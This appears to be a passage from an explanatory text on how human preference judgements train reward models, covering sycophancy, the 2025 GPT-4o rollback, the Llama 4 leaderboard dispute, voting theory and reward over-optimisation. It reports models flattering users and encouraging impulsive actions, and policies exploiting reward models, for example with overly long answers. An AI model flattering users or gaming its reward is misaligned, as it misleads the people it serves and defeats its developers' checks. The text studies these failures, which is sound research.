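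When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, people chose it about 59 percent of the time in both Bai and colleagues' data and Chatbot Arena, but only 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment. Over all comparisons, including the many in which both answers agreed with the user equally, people chose the answer that agreed more with the user more often than the one that agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Bai and colleagues' data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

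These gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. In Bai and colleagues' data, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but 3.4 points for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. For invalid claims of that kind, though, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these findings weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. The pressure to flatter depends on who judges, what they judge and what they are supposed to look for.

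A reward model can learn the wrong preference even when evaluators choose well. If users' claims in the training data are usually correct, evaluators will rightly prefer answers that agree with the user, and the model may learn to reward agreement itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a dataset contains enough cases in which the better answer contradicts the user.

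### Collecting better judgements

Stiennon and colleagues first made many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few contractors before writing instructions for a larger group. New contractors then went through paid training, where they learned which summaries the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough were kept. Contractors were paid by the hour, so they didn't earn more by rushing.

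Each contractor wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed once they knew the full story. The contractor then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale that also recorded confidence. Between 10 and 20 percent of each contractor's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and discuss differences, occasionally in one-to-one video calls.

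Standards can also shift as people gain experience or new people join. To detect this, in most batches the researchers had contractors compare the human reference summaries with summaries from the same imitation-trained model. A change in how often contractors chose the references would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant. This check cannot detect a bias that was present from the start.

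Ziegler and colleagues also gave their contractors instructions and example comparisons, and had five people answer 5 percent of the questions, but they collected judgements while the model was training instead of in batches. Stiennon and colleagues switched to batches and changed several other things at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the rise in agreement came from using batches, training the contractors or keeping in closer contact with them.

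Having several people judge the same pair reduces random error. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, one contractor agreed with a researcher 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three contractors did so 77 percent of the time. That increase is close to what random error alone would produce. Contractors also agreed with one another 72 percent of the time. If everyone shares the same underlying view and makes errors independently, this rate implies that each person is right about 83 percent of the time. The majority of three would then be right 92 percent of the time and would match a researcher about 78 percent of the time.

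The researchers nevertheless usually collected only one judgement per pair, to cover as many pairs as possible. Judging one pair three times makes its label more reliable, but judging three pairs once each shows the reward model more kinds of summary. Repeated judgements are more useful in a final evaluation, where each label must be reliable, and for finding comparisons that divide people. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), for example, five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of items. The paper proposes using such disagreement to measure how difficult an item is.

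Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing weak judgements from the training data. Low-confidence choices were less useful than high-confidence ones, but the reward model was more accurate with them than without them. Leaving out judgements from the contractors who agreed least with others did not help either. A person who is right 65 percent of the time still supplies some information. But the researchers had already fired their lowest-performing workers, so the result does not show that developers can accept judgements from anyone.

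### Users' votes and the GPT-4o update

Developers can also collect judgements from the people who use their products. These are plentiful, cover real requests and come from the person the answer was meant to help. But users receive no training, choose when to vote and may not know whether an answer is correct. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not whether they would have preferred a franker one.

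In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

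OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its fuller account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

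An example shows how adding a reward can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while a reward based on users' votes scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. With weights of 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.2 on the votes, the frank answer leads by 0.6 points. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, although neither reward's scores have changed. OpenAI's accounts do not give the actual weights or report a test of each change on its own, and the company called its explanation an early assessment.

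OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on what users liked.

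OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when trial results look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which might distinguish useful advice from pleasant advice but takes longer to measure. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on the summary project, considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all. In a comment included in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, he said that nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

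### A leaderboard based on votes

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Developers and journalists have followed the ranking closely, which gives developers a reason to train models to suit voters' tastes.

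In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena. The version that Meta released to the public behaved differently. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes the experimental model's answers as longer, more engaging and full of emojis. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), said that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised for human preference. Meta had labelled the model experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

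Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the leaderboard favoured a few large developers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 models before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose to publish only their best results. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this interest.

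Choosing the best of many results can inflate a score even if the models are equally good. If 27 equal models have scores with random errors of 10 points, the top score will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena estimated in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the inflation is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive. A lead of 11 points means winning 51.6 percent of contests instead of 50, so by this estimate the effect is small. LMArena also said that any developer could test models privately and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

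The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. They put the share of fully open-source models at 8.9 percent, but LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9 percent of the leaderboard. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7 percent. Together the two groups make up 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's figure.

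Singh and colleagues tested whether training on Arena data helps. When they raised its share of the training data from zero to 70 percent, their model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data can greatly improve results on similar prompts, but not how much a model would gain in the public vote.

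LMArena promised that when a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the released models' scores as provisional until each had received another 2,000 votes. New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but they are much less likely to correct one that is high because the developer tuned the model to give longer and livelier answers. The new voters probably have similar tastes to the old ones.

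## When evaluators want different things

Evaluators sometimes want different things, whereas those with a bias towards length or confidence may still be trying to judge the same quality. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined pairs of chatbot answers on which evaluators disagreed. In one pair, the user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed six considerations in 356 words, while the other took 53 words and left the choice to personal preference. This is a difference in taste, because some readers want the list and others don't.

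Another prompt, "Pretend you are a postgresql server", has two reasonable readings. One answer described what a database server is good at, and the other imitated its command line. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer rejected the idea and the other offered some ways, and the choice between them depends on the evaluator's values. The last example is a maths question about finding a generator, a number whose powers produce every member of a group. One answer proposed the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. An evaluator who prefers that answer has made a mistake, which more judgements would outvote, but they would not settle disagreements over readings or values.

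### Sorting disagreements by cause

The examples come from two datasets of roughly 10,000 pairs each, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which at least three people judged every pair. Evaluators preferred different answers on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair:

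| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Kind of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Two other causes each accounted for 5 percent or less. The researchers inferred every cause from the texts, and they agreed only moderately when they labelled the same pairs (a kappa of about 0.59). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but mistakes clearly explain only a minority of the disagreements.

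Newer work adds causes to this list. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, separates real conflicts from cases where both answers are correct, and from disagreements that follow from an earlier one. For example, two people who disagree about whom a comment insults will probably also disagree about what it implies, but they have only one dispute. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that some evaluators have no preference and choose an answer because the task requires it. Asking them again later can reveal this, since their choices tend to change. The paper suggests excluding such judgements or giving them less weight, while treating stable differences as information.

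### What one score leaves out

Suppose ten people compare answers A and B. Six slightly prefer A, which is worth 1 to them, while B is worth 0. The other four strongly prefer B, which is worth 5 to them, while A is worth 0. A wins the vote, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, above B. But B has the higher average value, at 4 × 5/10 = 2.0, compared with 6 × 1/10 = 0.6 for A.

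More comparisons would not help. If B were worth only 1 to the four people who prefer it, its average would fall to 0.4, below A's, but the votes would be the same. No method that uses only the votes can get both cases right. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that even unlimited comparisons don't always determine which answer has the higher average value.

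Asking people how strongly they feel would provide some of the missing information. But averaging their ratings treats one person's 5 as five times as strong as another person's 1, even though people use rating scales differently.

### Preference learning as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out what a reward model learns when people's choices depend on information the model isn't given, which they call hidden context. This might be an evaluator's income, or which of two sets of instructions the evaluator received. They prove that a reward model trained in the ordinary way on such choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average share of wins against the others.

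The comparison loss is lowest when, for every answer, the model's predicted average win rate equals the average win rate in the evaluators' comparisons. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the answer with the highest average win rate must get the highest score.

This rule can reject an answer that most people prefer to every other answer. Suppose three people rank A first, B second and C third, while two people rank B first, C second and A third. A beats both B and C by three votes to two. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's average win rate is (40 + 100)/2 = 70 percent, while A's is 60 percent. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. A policy trained on these scores would favour B, although most people prefer A.

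The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to appear, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique solution. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. If evaluators in the example had compared only A and B, A would have had the higher score, so a developer affects the result by choosing which answers people see. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the comparison with elections is also limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a policy can write endless new texts and the data change as it learns.

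Despite these limits, the theorem shows that the reward keeps the information in a Borda count, which averages where each person ranks an answer and ignores how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this count ranks answers in the same order as their average value if the hidden differences add independent random variation of the same kind to every answer. In their hypothetical example of the two orders differing, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The reward model learns to favour answers that leave the grants out, which are slightly better for most customers but much worse for those who need the money. Counting how much people care would fix this case, but the researchers warn that it could be dangerous elsewhere, because it gives more weight to people with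 extreme preferences.

Under a Borda count, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with five people, the three who like A best could pretend to prefer C to B. B's average would drop to 40 percent and C's would rise to 50, so A would win with 60. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

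Sometimes no answer beats all the others. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people, each of whom has a consistent ranking:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and persons 1 and 2 prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

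Munos and colleagues therefore replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers together and predicts the chance that a person prefers the first. Training becomes a game between two policies, each trying to write the answer that people prefer. The goal is the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)].

When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by changing, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In the example, a policy that always gives the same answer loses to some opponent two-thirds of the time. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its contests against any opponent, because (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2.

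At each training step, the policy writes one answer and an opponent writes another. In the version that did best, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. The reward is the predicted chance that the policy's answer wins, with a KL penalty.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also treats a divided population more fairly. If 34 percent of people share person 1's ranking and 33 percent share each of the others, C gets a slightly higher Bradley–Terry score. Maximising that score means always answering C, while the equilibrium gives A 32 percent of the time and B and C 34 percent each. The contrast is weaker in practice because ordinary training also has a KL penalty, so such a small difference in reward would hardly change the policy.

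In a summarisation test, a model judge preferred summaries from the best version of Nash learning to those from an ordinary reward-model policy 60 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues say that this doesn't show their method is superior, since the result also depends on the quality of the preference and reward models. Their example doesn't show how often majorities form loops in real data either. Training is also harder to keep stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how training might become unstable when a policy simply plays against itself, and adds a step to control this.

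Even at a perfect equilibrium, each of the three people gets their favourite answer only about a third of the time, whereas an assistant that knew who was asking could give them their favourite every time.

### Who judges, and what they can choose from

Learning what different evaluators want requires data that distinguish one evaluator from another. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rate their responses. They linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B was seven places higher among participants in Africa, and LLaMA 7B was seven places lower among those in Asia.

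In the US sample, participants who saw the most popular model in a group of up to four made it their first choice at most 45 percent of the time. Choosing at random among four models would give about 25 percent, so it was a clear favourite, but most participants still preferred another model.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, the model they chose seemed to suit the US population on average at least as well as the one a representative group chose, but it was worse for non-white participants.

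A varied group of evaluators needs varied answers to choose from. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, but they can't choose one if the model offers only secular answers. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India on their preferences among hand-picked answers to 60 everyday prompts. The answers expressed different values, and preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 language models almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. When the models wrote four answers to a prompt, on average only 15 percent of the sets included one with traditional values.

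When the researchers asked a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent. They then trained models to favour particular values, using answers to PRISM's prompts. Models trained on ordinary answers beat the originals about half the time, no better than chance, while those trained on the more varied answers won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The same model judge labelled the training data and graded the results, so the experiment shows that the preferences became learnable but not whether people would like the trained models.

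Community Alignment, a dataset built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the typical evaluator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. Such data are expensive, with pay ranging from $28 to $90 an hour.

### Predicting a range of scores

Instead of giving a single score, a reward model can predict how much people's opinions of an answer vary. Ordinary reward models' scores don't show this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2 to predict ratings from 1 to 5. The average gap between its predictions for the two answers in a pair was 1.57 points when evaluators agreed and 1.34 when they had strong, opposite preferences. Training a policy on these scores would therefore push it towards one side of a dispute nearly as strongly as towards an answer everyone prefers.

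Siththaranjan and colleagues instead give each answer a normal distribution with a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. The chance that A beats B becomes

Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the area to the left of *x* under the standard normal curve. If the means differ by 1, A wins 92 percent of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64 percent when both are 2. The second case could describe an answer that divides people.

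Zhang, Wang and colleagues improved the training by also using ties and the strength of each preference. They tested whether the model could tell pairs that divided evaluators from pairs they agreed on, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority votes scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, while the new model scored 0.62 and 0.58. The new model was as accurate as the Bradley–Terry models at picking the preferred answer, but it would still miss many disputes. It also needs several judgements per pair, which few datasets have. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets that do, the largest with about 40,000 comparisons.

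A developer must then decide how to handle a wide spread of predicted scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a cautious rule that scores each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution. They used comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25 percent of the time. A model that predicted a distribution did so 32 percent of the time when the researchers used the average, but only 13 percent when they used the 1st percentile. The distributional model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model. The cautious rule suits questions of safety, but for a poem it could favour bland work that nobody dislikes.

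### A reward for each person

Separate reward models could serve people with different preferences, but each would have less data to learn from. A model for each country would still pool people whose preferences differ a lot. A model for each person would avoid this, but would need enough information about that person.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested how well reward models recognise an individual's preferences. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one answer that met the user's own criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. The best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the answer that met the criteria for 72 to 76 percent of questions, depending on the subject. Because it had no information about the user, it must have relied on what people generally like. Human raters found the answers that avoided the criteria somewhat less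 helpful, which may have made the task easier.

The personalised reward models did worse. VPL scored 58 to 67 percent, and PAL did no better than guessing. The test was hard for them because the dataset has only one question per user, and some of the methods are meant to learn from several. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports about 94 percent accuracy for its personalised model on two other test sets. Personalisation can evidently work on some tasks, but general reward models remain hard to beat when little is known about the user.

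Users could also state what they want. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, trained reward models to judge whether an answer satisfies a given principle, such as clarity or avoiding repetition. A user can supply the principle when the model scores an answer. To make the training data, they used a language model to turn written feedback into principles with yes or no verdicts. The models scored 86.2 percent on RM-Bench and 81.4 percent on JudgeBench, two tests that mostly concern correctness.

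To get reliable data, Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if all the evaluators of an answer had mentioned something similar. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. The filter removes errors, but it also removes concerns that only one person had, which matter most for a personal reward. Users must also know what they want and be able to describe it, which is easy when they want a short answer and harder when they care about the tone of a condolence letter.

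### Average, choose or adapt

Developers of a shared assistant disagree about how much of this variety in preferences to keep. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) argues for consistency on practical grounds. When its developers mixed pairs with opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. Training on clear, consistent preferences improved results on all their benchmarks. But a benchmark with one correct choice per pair favours consistency, so these results can't show whether the models served people with minority preferences.

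*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues against pooling judgements, because the way developers combine them determines which valid interpretations the model can still learn. It adds that methods designed for diversity can have the same fault if they still end up selecting one target. For instance, predicting a wide range of scores changes little if the policy still learns to give everyone the answer with the highest average score.

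A developer can also choose a fixed policy for disputed cases, such as having the model ask what an ambiguous request means. This is predictable, but it may lower scores on common tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a model judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked for clarification.

Adapting to each user seems best for length, format and technical level, where the user bears nearly all the consequences. It is harder to defend when a preference harms the user or affects someone else. Kirk and colleagues cite people who want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them. In the pet example, an assistant that adapts to the owner's values ignores the animal's interests. Averaging isn't neutral either, because the pooled reward still favours one of the two answers.

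## Training too hard against a learned reward

Even if all evaluators agreed, a policy could raise its reward by producing answers that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation is training past the point where outputs stop improving, even though the proxy reward keeps rising.

A learned reward becomes less reliable the harder a developer trains against it, unlike a game result, which was as reliable at the end of AlphaGo Zero's training as at the start.

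### How selection favours errors

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.5 on average. Half of it, about 1.8, is quality, and the rest is error, because an answer is more likely to get the highest score if the reward model has overrated it.

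Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. The expected quality of an answer with a score of *s* is

*s* × Var(quality)/[Var(quality) + Var(error)].

The larger the errors, the more the score overstates quality. But under this rule quality still rises with the score, so selecting harder would improve quality, though by less than the score increases. The eventual fall in quality must have another cause.

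This probably happens because the reward model's errors are larger for answers unlike those that people judged. Suppose evaluators compared answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones were usually better because they left less out. The reward model may learn that length is good. Nothing in its data shows that a 2,000-word answer to a simple question is tiresome, so it gives that answer a very high score. A policy that starts out writing 150 words reaches 2,000 only after a lot of training, so the damage appears late. Gao and colleagues had seen policies in other experiments write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

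### Summaries that scored higher and got worse

Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training several policies against an early version of their reward model. They varied the size of the KL penalty, so that some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Contractors then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written reference summaries.

Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model's predicted ratings kept rising, but people liked the summaries less. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The researchers saw the same pattern when they optimised ROUGE, the word-overlap score, so it isn't limited to neural networks.

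This is the most direct evidence of over-optimisation in language models, because people made the final judgements. But each point on the curve needed a new batch of comparisons, which made it too expensive to measure how the decline depends on the size of the reward model or the amount of data.

### A stand-in for the evaluators

Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by replacing people with a reward model. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised answers against a proxy and checked the gold score at each stage.

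They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and using best-of-*n* sampling. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy generates *n* answers and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. This changes which answers a user sees without changing the policy's parameters.

To compare different amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting policy. Their distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which they measure in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence has a simple formula. Let *u* be the share of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. The starting policy produces all values of *u* equally often, while the best of *n* has a density of *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. If no answers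 tie, averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The gold score, measured as a gain over the starting policy, followed two curves:

best-of-*n*: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

In both formulas, α describes the initial improvement and β the rate at which the errors overtake it. Researchers have to estimate both separately for each method and reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on samples of up to 60,000. This test makes the formula more convincing than one fitted to all the data afterwards.

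### From the best of 4 to the best of 24 million

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* curve is *d*(1 − 0.25*d*). Its slope is 1 − 0.5*d*, so it peaks at *d* = 2, where the gain is 1. A distance of 2 means a KL divergence of 4 nats, which is the best of about 147 answers. The gain returns to zero at *d* = 4:

| Answers to choose from | KL (nats) | Distance *d* | Gain in gold score |
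|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, the best of 16 answers already gives 90 percent of the possible gain. Losing all of the gain would take 24 million answers to a single prompt, which a developer who uses best-of-*n* sampling normally couldn't afford. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

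The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-*n* curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance, so the reinforcement learning curve declines more gradually relative to its peak. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

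Reinforcement learning also used far more KL to achieve the same gain. A policy can change in ways that affect neither score but still add to the divergence, such as writing "whilst" instead of "while". A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be wrong for another. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, they looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

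Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but using the same ones four times did not. A larger policy gained less from training because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This result comes from only two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

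### What more comparisons are worth

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a neat rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose that the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. The best of many answers then lies about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the average, where *n* is the number of answers. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* answers, so it can't identify anything better than the best of those. The KL divergence limits the gain in a similar way, and whichever limit is lower applies. The achievable gain is therefore roughly proportional to

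√min(log *M*, KL).

A developer with more comparisons can therefore safely let the policy diverge further, but the safe divergence grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, *M*. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log *M* from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times the data only about doubles the safe divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain, log *M* explained 99.0 percent, and *M* itself only 57.1 percent. The experiment is good evidence of steeply diminishing returns, but the first two results are too close to favour either formula for that proxy. The researchers increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered only two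 prompts. Some of the benefit of more data may therefore have come from a greater variety of prompts.

They chose among answers that a fixed policy had already written, or reweighted those answers using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Neither method trains a policy. Whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning or for human comparisons is still unknown.

### Staying close and stopping early

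The usual precaution is the KL penalty, which in Gao and colleagues' experiments had the same effect as stopping training sooner. When policies had moved the same distance from their starting point, those trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score but no measurable improvement in the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

A strong penalty can prevent over-optimisation, but it also prevents some of the improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained a policy against a single reward model after deliberately mislabelling 25 percent of its comparisons. A penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation, but the final gold score was considerably lower than with weaker penalties.

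Stopping training early avoids the decline only if the developer knows when it begins. The proxy reward can't show this because it keeps rising. To find the peak, the developer has to check the proxy against reference judgements, which are more trusted, and collecting enough of them may be expensive. Even perfect timing only reaches the highest point on the existing curve, so improving further requires a better reward.

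### Asking several reward models

One way to improve the reward is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that one overrates may get a lower score from the others. Coste and colleagues trained five models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

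An invented example shows why the choice matters:

| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Answer B | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.08 |

One model badly overrates answer B. That is enough to give B the higher average, but the other two methods favour A.

In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation with either of the cautious methods. All three methods beat the typical single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with a quarter of the labels wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented it without noticeably reducing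 performance.

Running several reward models takes more computing than running one. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single network with three output layers reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using comparisons made by people. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by pretraining five language models from different random starting points and training each on the comparisons five times. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On one summarisation task, the largest models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. They disagreed even more about the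 output of a policy trained against one of them.

Combining five models helped, especially when their pretraining differed. Coste and colleagues built all their ensembles from one pretrained model, so the models in each ensemble probably varied less than they could have. Comparisons also leave an arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores for a prompt. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', it always supplies the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

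Some errors survived in every ensemble because all its members shared them. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants fell back on stock answer formats. Ensembles may have looked closer to a full solution in the earlier experiment because Coste and colleagues had flipped labels at random. Random mistakes tend to push different reward models in different directions, while a consistent bias in human judgements pushes them all the same way.

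### New judgements as the policy changes

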